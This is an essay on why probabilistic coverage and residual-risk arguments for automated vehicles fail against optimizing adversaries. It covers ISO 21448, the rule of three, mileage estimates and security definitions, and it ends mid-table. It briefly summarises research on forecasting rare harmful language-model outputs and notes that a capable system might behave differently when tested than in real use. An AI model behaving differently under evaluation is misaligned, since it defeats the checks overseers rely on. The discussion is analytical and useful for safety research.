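# Why probabilistic coverage arguments fail against an optimizing adversary

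## What a coverage claim says and what it assumes

Before a company releases a system that can hurt people, its engineers have to argue that the system is safe enough. They often base this argument on probability. They test the system in many of the situations it will meet, fix the failures they find, and conclude that any remaining failures are too rare to matter. Safety engineers, who deal with accidents, have built standards and regulations around this reasoning, but security engineers tend to distrust it because attackers look for the situations that the tests missed and then bring them about. The disagreement is about what the probabilities describe and who or what determines which situations occur.

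The International Organization for Standardization's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2019), an early version of ISO 21448, gives a small but complete example of a coverage argument by following an automatic emergency brake from design to release. A radar measures the distance to the vehicle ahead, and the brake engages when a collision looks imminent. But manhole covers, tunnels and drinks cans also return radar echoes, and a car that brakes hard for a manhole cover may be hit from behind. So the engineers limit how long or how hard the system can brake, and they test the known trouble spots on a track, in simulation or on long drives. Their fixes handle all of these except a moving drinks can, which they accept on the assumption that a can very rarely moves in front of a car. They then do a long endurance run, representative of the market where the car will be sold,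 to gather statistical evidence about situations that nobody thought of. The results meet the targets, and the engineers judge the remaining risk acceptable.

It is a sensible decision. It also depends on nobody making a habit of rolling cans into traffic.

### Scenarios, coverage and residual risk

A scenario is a described course of events that a system may have to handle. In the current edition of the standard (ISO, 2022), a scenario consists of scenes (snapshots of the road and everything on it) joined by actions and events over time. Engineers use the term logical scenario for a description with ranges of values, such as a pedestrian crossing in front of the car at a range of speeds and distances. Fixing every value turns it into a concrete scenario, which a tester can run. One logical scenario contains an enormous number of concrete ones, so testers run only some of them.

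The natural distribution, which reliability engineers call the operational profile, is how often each scenario occurs when nobody selects scenarios to cause failure. A commuter's car, for example, meets brake lights every few minutes but may never meet a loose horse. A coverage claim states that the tests exercised a sufficient share of the relevant scenarios. Residual risk is the probability of harm per use, hour or mile that remains after testing and correction.

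People easily slide from a coverage claim to a statement about residual risk, and the step is invalid. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, point out that even 100% coverage on some criterion leaves the residual risk unknown, a problem that software engineers met long before self-driving cars. Their definition of the failure rate makes the gap visible. Let $\theta_i$ be the probability that the system fails in a random concrete version of logical scenario $i$, and $w_i$ the share of that scenario in the natural distribution. The probability of failure in a randomly arriving scenario is then

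$$\theta = \sum_i \theta_i w_i$$

A coverage figure includes neither the $\theta_i$ nor the $w_i$. Suppose a car's system passes one concrete test in each of 100 listed logical scenarios, so coverage of the list is complete. Suppose also that in one of them, cyclists at dusk, the system fails in 10% of the concrete versions, so a single random test has a 90% chance of missing the problem. If cyclists at dusk make up 5% of the scenarios the car meets, this problem causes a failure in one scenario in 200. If they make up one in 100,000, it causes a failure in one in a million, but the test report is the same.

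Lists of scenarios are still useful. Testers who know the scenarios' weights can use them to estimate the failure rate from scenario tests, as Zhao and colleagues acknowledge. Scenario tests can also find faults that random driving would take a very long time to reach, though finding more faults may add little safety. Zhao and colleagues cite a study of large IBM software systems in which over 60% of the faults were "5,000-year bugs", each causing a failure about once in 5,000 years of operation. Removing such a fault barely changes $\theta$, as long as failures occur only as often as they would under the natural distribution.

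European regulators ask for both kinds of evidence. Under the EU's 2022 rules for approving automated driving systems, the manufacturer must show how the system handles set scenarios such as lane changes, turns and a crossing pedestrian, and must separately define acceptance criteria for the overall residual risk. DGITM's *Safety demonstration of automated road transport systems* (2022), a methodological paper from the French transport ministry, addresses the objection that choosing scenarios regardless of frequency conflicts with a method that weights everything by frequency. It answers that the set scenarios supplement the weighted calculation rather than replace it, so the claim about residual risk still has to come from frequencies.

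### The four areas of ISO 21448

ISO 21448 concerns hazards that arise when a system works as designed but the design is not good enough for the situation, as with the radar and the can. It sorts scenarios by whether the engineers know of them and whether the system handles them safely.

| | Safe | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | Area 1: keep or enlarge | Area 2: improve the system or restrict its use |
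| **Unknown** | Area 4: no action | Area 3: find what can be found, and bound the rest |

During development, engineers try to shrink both unsafe areas. When they discover an unknown unsafe scenario, it becomes known, and a fix or restriction then makes it safe. In 2019, ISO suggested picturing each area's size as the proportion of scenarios in it. At the end of development, the manufacturer argues that the unsafe areas are small, so the probability of encountering an unsafe scenario is low enough.

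Inferring the probability of meeting a scenario from a proportion of scenarios requires the natural distribution, because an area may contain a few scenarios that come up every day or thousands that never come up.

For known unsafe scenarios the engineers can at least run the tests. For unknown ones they have no list, and ISO's solution is, roughly, to drive a lot and see. The 2019 edition calls for "sufficient testing under sufficiently random operating conditions", and its menu of methods includes long-term vehicle tests, fleet tests, randomized inputs and analysis of worst cases. The manufacturer has to justify the length of the tests and explain why their inputs represent the conditions of real use. The stated goal is to minimize the unknown unsafe area as far as an acceptable level of effort allows. (The effort meant is the manufacturer's own.)

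The 2022 edition, which uses "hazardous" instead of "unsafe", makes the requirement more quantitative. According to *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025), the results must demonstrate that the residual risk from unknown hazardous scenarios meets acceptance criteria set in advance. After release, the manufacturer must monitor the field to check, among other things, whether the risk estimate was right. In the standard's emergency brake example, the criterion comes from traffic statistics, and unintended braking must be no more likely than the rear-end collisions that human drivers already cause.

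That turns unknown failure scenarios into a statistical problem. The engineers do not have to identify the scenarios that would defeat the system, as long as they can show that, taken together, those scenarios rarely occur.

### The rule of three

The simplest way to show it is to test for a long time without a failure. Let $p$ be the probability that the system fails in a scenario drawn from the natural distribution. It passes one test with probability $1-p$, and $n$ independent tests with probability $(1-p)^n$. A clean record is compatible with many values of $p$, so the tester looks for the largest one that would still produce such a record 5% of the time. Cook (2010), in *Estimating the chances of something that hasn’t happened yet*, gives the derivation in a few lines. Set

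$$(1-p)^n = 0.05$$

and take natural logarithms of both sides:

$$n\ln(1-p) = \ln(0.05) \approx -3$$

For small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$, which leaves

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

This is the rule of three. After 3,000 tests without failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/3,000, or one failure in a thousand scenarios. (The exact value is 0.000998.) A system that failed once in a thousand scenarios would pass all 3,000 tests with probability $0.999^{3000}$, or about 5%.

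The 95% bound means that a system worse than one in a thousand had less than one chance in twenty of producing this record. The true rate might be zero. The bound does not mean there is a 95% probability that the rate is below one in a thousand, because that probability also depends on a judgement, made before the tests, about how good the system was likely to be. The bound is also one-sided. A two-sided 95% interval uses 0.025 in place of 0.05, as in statistical notes at the University of York, and gives an upper limit of about 3.7/$n$.

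ISO has the same rule for distance or time. To support a target rate $\lambda$ with confidence $\alpha$, the vehicle must cover

$$\tau = -\frac{\ln(1-\alpha)}{\lambda}$$

without an incident. At 95% confidence this is again about $3/\lambda$; a manufacturer content with 63% needs only $1/\lambda$. For rare harms either distance can outgrow what anyone can drive.

One failure damages a test record more than most people would expect. In the zero-failure test that Betschinske and colleagues describe, the tester may not respond to a failure by driving for longer, because the extension would raise the chance of passing a bad system above the promised 5%. If the failure is serious enough, the engineers must modify the system and start a new test. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) considers the same situation for cautious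 assessors who reason from prior beliefs. They all need the same number of failure-free trials to reach 95% confidence, but their requirements differ after a single failure, and in one of the four cases analysed no finite amount of further failure-free evidence restores the lost confidence.

Each step of the derivation relies on something about the world.

The $p$ in the tests must equal the $p$ in use, so the tests must come from the distribution that the system will meet in use. Test planners try to match that distribution. The data-collection plan in the 2019 emergency-brake example calls for 50% of the driving by day, 35% at night and 15% at dusk, with 65% in clear, dry weather and 5% in fog. Such a plan matches the natural distribution along the dimensions that the planners thought to specify.

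Multiplying the pass probabilities is valid only if the trials are independent. Three thousand runs through the same junction on the same sunny afternoon are not independent, so they are closer to one test than to 3,000.

Using one value of $p$ throughout assumes that the system doesn't change, but developers usually update automated vehicles during road testing. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) treats a significant new version, or a move to another country, as a change in the failure rate, so the statistics have to handle the old and new rates together. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that a constant rate and independent events may not hold in practice, but still consider the models useful approximations, which seems fair for ordinary driving.

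Finally, the scenarios that arise in use must not depend on what the tests contained. This is part of the assumption that tests and use share a distribution, but violating it can affect the failure rate very differently from ordinary drift. If weather and traffic change after release so that no scenario becomes more than twice as common as it was in the tests, the failure rate can at most double, for example from one in a thousand to two in a thousand. That limit does not apply if the distribution shifts towards the failing scenarios *because* they fail, and a one-in-a-million scenario can then occur every time.

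### Where an optimizing adversary can sit

An optimizing adversary is anything that searches for failing scenarios and makes them occur. The obvious example is an attacker who chooses the system's inputs. ISO 21448 deliberately excludes attackers. The 2022 edition does not apply to cybersecurity threats, which have their own standard, or to deliberate actions that clearly violate the intended use, which ISO calls feature abuse. Handling these separately is reasonable, but it means that a release under ISO 21448 includes no claim about attackers.

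The same boundary appears in a companion example in the 2019 edition, a lane-keeping system that steers a drifting car back and warns drivers who take their hands off the wheel. In the endurance run, the only way found to fool the hands-on sensor is to alter the steering wheel intentionally. The example classes this as abuse, and the system passes. But a driver who alters the wheel wants to rest his arms, not to crash, and he will keep trying things until the warning stops.

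The development process can also act as an optimizing adversary. Engineers who find a failure, fix it and rerun the same scenario are doing their job, but each round fits the system more closely to the test set, and a clean result on that set gradually stops being evidence about scenarios outside it. Machine learning speeds this up because training automatically adjusts the system to reduce measured failures. Fresh tests help only in part if developers keep submitting versions until one passes. Suppose twenty versions each fail once in a thousand scenarios, and each is given its own 3,000 random tests. Any one version has a 5% chance of passing them all. The chance that at least one of the twenty does so is about 64%, and that version goes to market with a certificate that the 3/$n$ rule appears to support.

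The remaining place is the system under test. Betschinske and colleagues cite a milder form of the problem from earlier work on vehicle safety, which is that a continuously automated system may significantly influence the situations in which it operates, so probabilities measured for one system may not apply to another. If the system is optimizing for something, its choices will favour some situations over others. For example, a route planner might pick whichever manoeuvre it predicts to be quickest and safe. If its model overlooks oncoming traffic at certain junctions, turns across those junctions will look quick and safe, so the planner will favour them and encounter the situations its model gets wrong more often than a random driver would. A more capable system might also distinguish a test from real use and behave differently in each.

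The failure rate depends on how many candidate scenarios a process can try, whether earlier results guide its next attempt, and whether it can make the scenario it finds happen on the road. Intent doesn't enter the mathematics, whether the process is an attacker who wants an accident or a planner or training process with no such aim. For example, ISO's 2019 text describes an optical illusion, a drawing of a child running into the road, that is used in some areas to alert drivers. The artist designs it to deceive human eyes, but it can also lead a vision system to detect a child who is not there.

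## The case for statistical claims in safety engineering

Most road deaths happen in crashes that nobody planned. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND, counts 32,719 deaths and 2.3 million reported injuries on American roads in 2013. An engineer who wants self-driving cars to reduce those figures has to know how often the cars would crash in the same traffic. The natural distribution of driving conditions is the right one for estimating that rate, because hazards such as fog and drunk drivers don't depend on how the cars were tested.

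Safety engineers want a numerical estimate of risk because other people can use it. An outsider can check it against crash reports, and a regulator can compare it with the record of human drivers. A team with a hundred known problems and time to fix ten can rank them by how often each would hurt somebody. That ranking depends on how often a situation arises as well as how dangerous it is. *Scenario Metrics for the Safety Assurance Framework of Automated Vehicles* (de Gelder, Singh and colleagues, 2025), a review, separates exposure (how likely a car is to meet a scenario) from criticality (how dangerous the scenario is), because a very dangerous scenario may be very rare.

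Testers can also use a numerical estimate of risk to decide when to stop. Speed, distance and weather can be combined in infinitely many ways, so engineers have to divide these continuous quantities into bins, somewhat arbitrarily, before they can call any set of tests complete. Zhao and colleagues therefore want the stopping decision to depend on how much residual risk the assessor will accept.

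### How many miles would be enough

Kalra and Paddock asked how far a fleet would have to drive to demonstrate its safety by driving alone. Their first calculation applies the rule of three, treating each mile as a trial. American drivers were involved in 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so demonstrating a rate that low at 95% confidence takes about $3/(1.09\times10^{-8})$, or 275 million, miles without a death. A hundred cars averaging 25 miles per hour, day and night, would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

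But a fleet exactly as good as human drivers would probably kill about three people over 275 million miles. So Kalra and Paddock also worked out how far the cars must go to measure a death rate to within 20%. For a count of $x$ deaths, the 95% interval extends about $1.96/\sqrt{x}$ either side of the estimate, as a fraction of the estimate. Setting that fraction to 0.2 gives

$$x = \left(\frac{1.96}{0.2}\right)^2 \approx 96$$

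At the human death rate, the same hundred cars would need 400 years to drive the 8.8 billion miles in which 96 deaths are expected. Safer cars would need even more miles, because halving the death rate doubles the distance needed to produce 96 deaths. Injuries are much easier to study. At 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, about four million injury-free miles would support a claim that the cars match human drivers' injury rate.

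A contributor to *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a discussion on the System Safety mailing list, points out that a fleet of 100,000 cars, rather than a hundred, would cover the 8.8 billion miles in 14 years if each car were driven for an hour a day, 250 days a year. The arithmetic is right, but those are customers' cars, so the evidence arrives after the release decision it was supposed to inform. Weissensteiner and Stettinger (2024), in *Explainable Safety Argumentation for the Deployment of Automated Vehicles*, call crash statistics a lagging metric for this reason. They propose basing the release decision on how much of the scenario space the tests covered, weighted by how often each part occurs. They think searching for critical scenarios helps developers but shouldn't be the purpose of safety validation, because finding counterexamples doesn't produce a general statement about how the car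 performs.

Another message in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* defends mileage calculations as a test of other people's claims. A claim is overoptimistic if the evidence for it would be insufficient even with no change in the car or the roads. The message's author also thinks RAND's version of the calculation is unrealistic because it ignores everything the developers knew about the car before its first mile.

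### A fleet that has driven the miles

Ten years later, one fleet has nearly covered the first of those distances. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, says its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Atlanta, Austin and the San Francisco Bay Area. That is still too few miles to analyze fatal crashes separately, as Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus* notes, so the published comparison uses more common harms.

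Waymo reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers on comparable streets, a reduction of 82%. For crashes that killed or seriously injured someone, the rates are 0.01 and 0.21, a reduction of 95%. Waymo plots 95% intervals around its rates, using an exact Poisson method. The same method, applied to the published totals with the human benchmark treated as exact, gives a reduction in injury crashes of between about 79% and 85%. The interval for serious crashes is wider, roughly 85% to 99%, because there were only about three, compared with 58 expected from human drivers.

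These intervals account for chance variation in Waymo's crash counts but not for error in the human benchmark. Waymo excludes freeways from the benchmark and adjusts it for the parts of each city where its cars drive most. It also raises the human injury rate because an estimated 32% of injury crashes are not reported to the police. Without that correction, the human rate would be about 2.56 per million miles and the reduction about 74%. The reduction would still be large, but the correction changes it by more than the width of the interval.

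Researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, addressed the reporting problem by filtering the crashes of automated vehicles. For *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the narratives of 736 crashes involving driverless or supervised test vehicles from several companies and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. They concluded that a reasonable person would have, or possibly would have, reported 22% of them. They found that Waymo's driverless cars had 68% fewer such crashes per mile than human drivers in the same areas from 2021 to 2024. The cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often and were rear-ended 40% less often.

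The overall figure combines very different results from different cities. Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026) reports reductions of 76% in Phoenix and 35% in San Francisco, but a slightly higher rate than human drivers in Austin, where the sample was small. In IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the institute's president calls the cars safer than human drivers "on a limited scale". Critics in Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) object that the average human driver's car may be old and lack automatic emergency braking, so the difference may be due more to brakes than to autonomous software. In the same article, Phil Koopman, a vehicle safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, says that aggregate dashboards can serve as public relations and play down edge cases.

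Even so, this is a good statistical claim. Waymo publishes its crash identifiers, so outsiders can redo the count, and an independent group using a different method also found a large reduction. People have presumably done some hostile things to the cars over those 271 million miles, and the count includes any crashes that followed. The record therefore covers attacks at the frequency and skill that the cars happened to meet up to June 2026.

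### Getting more from less driving

A manufacturer without a fleet needs another method. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) describes the one BMW used for its first Level 3 system, meaning a car that drives itself under set conditions but may ask a person to take over. BMW's system handles motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h while the driver looks elsewhere. Werling and colleagues use the term "approval trap" for building such a car first and then trying to measure its failure rate by driving. They instead measure the parts and calculate the risk of the whole, an approach that borrows from nuclear and aviation engineering.

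The engineers start by listing the hazard scenarios and designing a system with redundant components. For each scenario, they collect data on how often it arises and how often each component fails in it, and they record how uncertain each estimate is. They then calculate the overall risk by simulating the scenarios many times with randomly drawn values. A sensitivity analysis identifies which uncertain quantities affect the result most, and therefore where more data would help. The target is a positive risk balance, which roughly means the system must prevent more harm than it causes.

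A simplified example shows how much driving this can save. A car has a camera, a lidar and a radar, and brakes for a pedestrian if at least two of them detect one. In 1,000 representative encounters the three sensors miss the pedestrian zero, one and two times. Werling and colleagues estimate each sensor's failure probability as the number of misses plus one, divided by the number of encounters plus two, which gives 1/1002, 2/1002 and 3/1002. (A sensor with a perfect record therefore still gets a probability above zero.) The car fails to brake when at least two sensors miss together. If they fail independently, the probability is

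$$p = p_1p_2 + p_1p_3 + p_2p_3 - 2p_1p_2p_3 \approx 1.1\times10^{-5}$$

Testing the complete car as a black box would take about 100,000 successful stops to reach the same estimate. The design and the independence assumption reduce the data needed by a factor of 100.

Nearly all of that saving comes from assuming that the sensors fail independently. Suppose one encounter in 10,000 involves a condition, perhaps heavy spray, that defeats two of the sensors at once. This cause alone would make the car fail about ten times as often as the calculation predicts, and there is a 90% chance that the condition never appeared in the 1,000 encounters on record. An attacker would have every reason to look for such a condition. Werling and colleagues present independence as a first approximation, which they justify by the sensors' different physics, and BMW's framework handles dependent performance in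 a separate step.

Testers can also save driving by choosing scenarios instead of waiting for them. Zhao and colleagues argue that this practice, which much of the industry prefers, lacks a statistical foundation, and they offer the beginnings of one. They imagine a car with a single fault that causes failure with probability $q$ in a random scenario. Testers run $t$ scenarios and repair the fault if they see it. After tests drawn at random from the natural distribution, the expected failure probability is

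$$q(1-q)^t$$

Now let the testers divide the scenarios into types and run $t_i$ tests of type $i$, each with probability $d_i$ of exposing the fault. The expected failure probability becomes

$$q\prod_i(1-d_i)^{t_i}$$

Whether random or scenario tests are more likely to miss a fault depends on where the fault is. Suppose a car undergoes 10,000 tests, either sampled at random from ordinary driving or spread equally over 100 scenario types. If the fault is in a type that makes up 0.1% of driving, and the car fails 5% of the time in that type, random tests miss it with probability 61% and scenario tests with probability 0.6%. If the fault is instead in a type that makes up 20% of driving, and the car fails there only once in a thousand times, random tests miss it with probability 14% and scenario tests with probability 90%, because 99% of the scenario tests cover other types. Under these assumptions,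 scenario tests do better when the faulty type's share of driving is well below one divided by the number of types (here 1%), and random tests do better when it is well above.

Most scenario tests run in simulators, so Zhao and colleagues also propose a check on whether simulated and real results agree. In their example, 500 real scenarios produce 17 near-misses, a rate of 3.4%, and 2,000 simulated ones produce 45, or 2.25%. This gap fails their criterion. After engineers improve the simulator, its rate is 2.9%, which passes, and 50,000 more simulated runs narrow the 95% interval to 2.69% to 2.98%. That interval covers only the simulator's rate, while the estimate of the real rate still rests on 17 events in 500, which are compatible with anything from about 2% to 5%. Zhao and colleagues accept that the check can expose a bad simulator but can't prove that a simulator is good without further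 evidence. Crashes are far rarer than near-misses, so the 500 real scenarios would usually contain none.

### Estimating what nobody has seen

All of these methods need some account of the scenarios missing from the data. Statisticians have a surprisingly simple tool for part of this problem, which I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing. Let $N$ be the number of observations and $N_1$ the number of types that appear exactly once. The Good-Turing estimate of the probability that the next observation belongs to a type not yet seen is

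$$\frac{N_1}{N}$$

Suppose a test fleet records 2,000 encounters at junctions, and engineers sort them into types. Most types appear dozens of times, but 30 appear only once, including a horse-drawn carriage and a man directing traffic with a broom. Dividing 30 by 2,000 gives an estimate that about 1.5% of future encounters will be of a type not yet recorded.

We can see why this works by removing one of the 2,000 encounters at random and asking whether its type would be new to someone who had seen only the other 1,999. It would be new exactly when that type appears once in the whole record, which is true of 30 of the 2,000 encounters.

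If the car handles every type already seen, its failure rate is at most about 1.5%, and lower if it handles some of the new ones. The figure depends on how finely the engineers sort encounters into types. If they count every colour of car as a separate type, almost everything appears once and the estimate approaches 100%. The estimate also assumes that future encounters come from the same distribution as the record. Because it is the combined probability of all unseen types, it doesn't show how many there are. Three unseen types or three million could make up the same 1.5%, which hardly matters to a commuter but matters a lot to someone looking for a type the car can't handle.

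### Where testing runs out

Reliability engineers have themselves described the limits of this approach, as the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli did in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). Critical aircraft systems have targets of around one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. By the rule of three, supporting that figure would require three billion failure-free hours of operation, which is about 340,000 years on one machine or 340 years on a thousand machines.

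Butler and Finelli considered the obvious ways to avoid such long testing. One is to track failures as programmers remove bugs and extrapolate the improvement, but this means extrapolating to failure rates far below any that anyone has observed. Another is to have separate teams write several versions of a program and let the versions vote, much like BMW's three sensors. If the versions fail independently, multiplying their failure probabilities gives a tiny probability of joint failure. But experiments had already found that separately written programs fail on the same inputs more often than they would if their failures were independent. Showing that such joint failures are rare enough would take about as many hours of testing as the multiplication was supposed to save.

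Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993) by asking what a clean record should lead one to expect. Suppose an assessor starts with no view about the failure rate (formally, a uniform prior over all rates) and then sees $t$ hours without failure. The probability of getting through a further $s$ hours is

$$\frac{t}{t+s}$$

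After 1,000 hours without failure, a system has an even chance of surviving the next 1,000 hours and about a one in a thousand chance of surviving the next million. To claim an even chance of a billion failure-free hours, an assessor needs either a billion such hours already or a strong prior belief that the system is extremely reliable. Littlewood and Strigini looked for other evidence that could justify such a belief, including good development practice and the record of similar products, and found none that came close.

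Their objection applies to ordinary accidents, with no adversary involved. Thirty-two years later, Zhao and colleagues, including Strigini, still described ultra-high reliability as a core challenge for automated vehicles. They see promise in combining tests with prior knowledge, but say that how to choose suitable priors is an open problem.

### Forecasting rare behaviour in language models

Developers of language models face the same shortage of tests, since a model may answer a few thousand questions during evaluation and billions after release. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues tried to predict behaviour after release from the small sample. Their work, carried out largely at the AI company Anthropic, uses the fact that a model's answers to the same question vary. Each query therefore has an elicitation probability, the chance that it produces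 some unwanted behaviour such as instructions for making a dangerous chemical. Evaluators can estimate this probability by repeated sampling, or calculate it for a particular output from the probabilities the model assigns to words. A query that has never produced the behaviour may still have a measurable chance of doing so, which a simple count of failures would miss.

The forecast uses the few queries with the highest elicitation probabilities. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that hydrologists use to estimate hundred-year floods from shorter records, suggests that the upper tail of many distributions has a regular shape. Jones and colleagues transform each probability $p$ into $-\ln(-\ln p)$ and fit a straight line to the logarithm of the share of queries above each value. Extending the line gives the highest probability to expect among $n$ queries:

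$$-\ln p_{\max}(n) \approx c\,n^{-b}$$

Here $b$ and $c$ come from the fit. As an invented example, suppose the worst of 1,000 queries has an elicitation probability of about 1 in 22,000, so $-\ln p_{\max}$ is 10, and $b$ is 0.2. Each tenfold increase in queries then divides $-\ln p_{\max}$ by about 1.6. The worst of a million queries would produce the behaviour about 8% of the time, even though nobody saw it in the test.

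Jones and colleagues checked their forecasts against samples up to three orders of magnitude larger than the set of queries used for the fit. When they forecast the worst query's risk of drawing out dangerous chemical information, about 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the measured value. That may be accurate enough to warn a developer before release, though a factor of ten is a wide margin for a regulator with a fixed limit.

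The method assumes that test queries and deployment queries are drawn independently from the same distribution. It forecasts the worst case among $n$ random queries, which is closer to what an attacker cares about than an average is. But a user who rewords a request after each refusal is not drawing queries at random.

### Does reliability also cover attacks?

Some practitioners think safety engineers already deal with attackers, provided they set their targets high enough. Kevin Driscoll, an engineer at the aerospace company Honeywell, made this argument on the System Safety mailing list. In *The Intertwining of Safety and Security*, Driscoll (2016) uses Murphy to stand for natural failures and Satan for human attackers. He says the two are indistinguishable at reliability targets of around one failure in ten million hours or stricter, because over that much time nature can produce anything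 an attacker could. A system correctly designed for safety would then cover safety-relevant attacks as well, and if an attack defeated it, its safety claims would have been invalid even without attackers.

Driscoll makes one exception, for coordinated attacks on independent components. This is a big exception because redundant designs get their very low failure rates from the assumption that independent components won't fail together. Chris Johnson, a computer scientist at the University of Glasgow, suggested another, for repeated attacks by someone who plans strategically and looks for weaknesses systematically. He wrote that accidental failures would have to be very persistent to match such an attacker. Driscoll answered that they can be. He had seen three-way Byzantine failures, in which faulty components give conflicting information to different parts of a system, occur several times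 a minute, despite having far less than ten million hours of hands-on experience.

That is good evidence that engineers underestimate strange natural failures, but it doesn't establish that a low failure rate covers attacks. A target of one failure in ten million hours limits only the total rate of failures, so a system can meet it and still fail on an input that occurs naturally once in a billion hours. For example, a brake controller might check each message with a 32-bit checksum, a number calculated from the message's contents. Random corruption gets past this check about once in 4.3 billion times. If noise corrupts one message an hour, the controller accepts a bad one about every 490,000 years, which easily meets Driscoll's target. An attacker with access to the same wire can calculate the correct checksum for a false message, and the controller will accept it on the first attempt. This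 attack involves one component and no coordination, so Driscoll's exception doesn't include it.

His argument works better for systems whose designers assume that a faulty component may do anything, as engineers who plan for Byzantine failures often do. A system that tolerates arbitrary behaviour from any one component also tolerates an attacker who controls one component. This protection comes from the design assumption and does not depend on how often such faults occur.

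## The case against coverage claims in security engineering

Security engineers were contrasting Satan with Murphy two decades before Driscoll did. In *Programming Satan's Computer* (1995), Anderson and Needham used this contrast to explain why people kept getting cryptographic protocols wrong. A cryptographic protocol is a short exchange of messages by which computers identify each other or agree on a secret key. It is harder to get right than its two to five messages may suggest, because an opponent may control the network that carries them. They compare designing for such a network to programming a computer whose answers are "subtly and maliciously wrong at the most inconvenient possible moment".

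One example is a fraud at a large British bank. The bank wanted its cash machines to work overnight while the mainframe was busy, so it stored each customer's encrypted PIN on the card's magnetic strip, and the machine checked the typed PIN against the strip. Nothing tied the PIN to the account number. A thief with a card encoder replaced the account number on his own card with someone else's, typed his own PIN and withdrew the other person's money. He then taught the trick to other thieves. In ordinary use, a card practically never acquires another customer's account number while keeping its own PIN, so millions of correct withdrawals would not have exposed the flaw.

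A subtler flaw survived for seventeen years in a protocol that Needham himself had designed with Michael Schroeder. Alice and Bob each have a public key, which anyone can use to encrypt a message that only the key's owner can read. They identify themselves to each other in three steps:

1. Alice sends Bob her name and a fresh random number, encrypted for Bob.
2. Bob returns Alice's number with a random number of his own, encrypted for Alice.
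3. Alice returns Bob's number, encrypted for Bob.

Only Bob could have read Alice's number and only Alice could have read Bob's, so each seems to have proof of the other's identity. The attack, which Lowe published in 1995, begins when Alice starts an honest conversation with Charlie. Charlie decrypts her first message, re-encrypts it for Bob and sends it on. Bob thinks the message is from Alice and sends a reply that Charlie can't read, so Charlie passes it to Alice. She takes it for Charlie's reply, extracts Bob's number and returns it to Charlie, who uses it to convince Bob that he is talking to Alice. Bob could have prevented this by including his name in his reply, because Alice was expecting Charlie's name.

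Charlie never breaks the encryption. He has to re-encrypt one message correctly and forward another unchanged. A noisy network is unlikely to do this by accident, because noise garbles messages.

In his foreword to Anderson's textbook *Security Engineering* (2001), Schneier writes that a reliable program has to cope with random errors, while a secure one has to cope with an intelligent adversary who keeps trying to make it fail in the worst way at the worst time.

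In *EC 61508 and cybersecurity*, posted to the System Safety mailing list, Bishop (2015) agreed with a colleague that engineers can trace the consequences of an event in the same way whether it is accidental or deliberate. A valve that closes at the wrong moment does the same damage whoever closed it. But accident analysis starts from a fairly static set of causes, such as equipment and power failures, whereas people keep inventing new attacks on the same system. Bishop added that accidental events have a relatively constant likelihood, while the likelihood of deliberate events varies and is hard to quantify. A newly published attack technique can therefore make a system unsafe even if neither the system nor its surroundings have changed.

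### Probability in a cryptographic definition

Cryptographers still use probabilities, but they apply them to something the attacker can't choose. The brake controller's 32-bit checksum catches nearly all random corruption but doesn't stop an attacker on the same wire. A message authentication code could replace the checksum with a tag that the sender computes from the message and a secret key. The controller has the same key and accepts a message only if the tag is right. The attacker can still read and write on the wire but can't calculate the tag without the key.

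A definition of security for such a code begins by stating the attacker's limits. An attacker $A$ may obtain valid tags for up to $m$ messages of its own choosing, make up to $q$ attempts to get a new message accepted, and compute for up to $t$ steps. The code is secure to level $\varepsilon$ if, for *every* attacker within those limits,

$$\Pr[A \text{ gets a forged message accepted}] \le \varepsilon$$

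This is a worst-case claim. The probability comes from the random choice of the key and any random choices $A$ makes. It requires no assumption about which attackers exist or which messages they prefer. The defender can justify the number because the defender draws the key at random and keeps it secret.

For an ideal 32-bit tag, $\varepsilon$ is $q/2^{32}$. A single attempt succeeds with probability one in 4.3 billion, the same as for the checksum under random noise, but this figure holds for any false message the attacker chooses. An attacker who makes a thousand attempts a second can try every possible tag for one message in 50 days, so a controller that does not limit wrong tags needs longer tags. With 128 bits, the same search would take about $10^{28}$ years.

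Cryptographers can rarely prove such a bound outright, so they usually prove that anyone who could break the scheme could also solve a mathematical problem assumed to be infeasible. The bound also covers only the attacks in the definition. If a garage keeps the brake key in a readable file on a laptop, an attacker who reads the file gets in, even though $\varepsilon$ is as small as before. Anderson and Needham report that attackers rarely attacked the encryption algorithm directly, and that most of the security failures in surveys of banks and electricity meters came from blunders in design and management.

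### Rating effort instead of frequency

A phone or a payment card is too complicated for a proof that covers the whole device, so evaluators estimate how much effort a successful attack would take. Under Common Criteria, an international scheme for evaluating the security of computer products, this estimate is the attack potential. Ruiz Gualda (2009), in *The public domain and the CEM attack potential mismatch*, lists its five factors as elapsed time, expertise, knowledge of the product, window of opportunity and equipment. Evaluators give points for each factor and add them up. The ranges for four of the factors, from GlobalPlatform (2026), an industry association for secure devices, show how the scoring works:

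| Factor | Easy end | Hard end |
|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Under a week: 1 | Over six months: 19 |
| Expertise | Layman: 0 | Multiple experts: 8 |
| Knowledge of the product | Public: 0 | Critical: 11 |
| Window of opportunity | Unlimited: 0 | Difficult: 10 |

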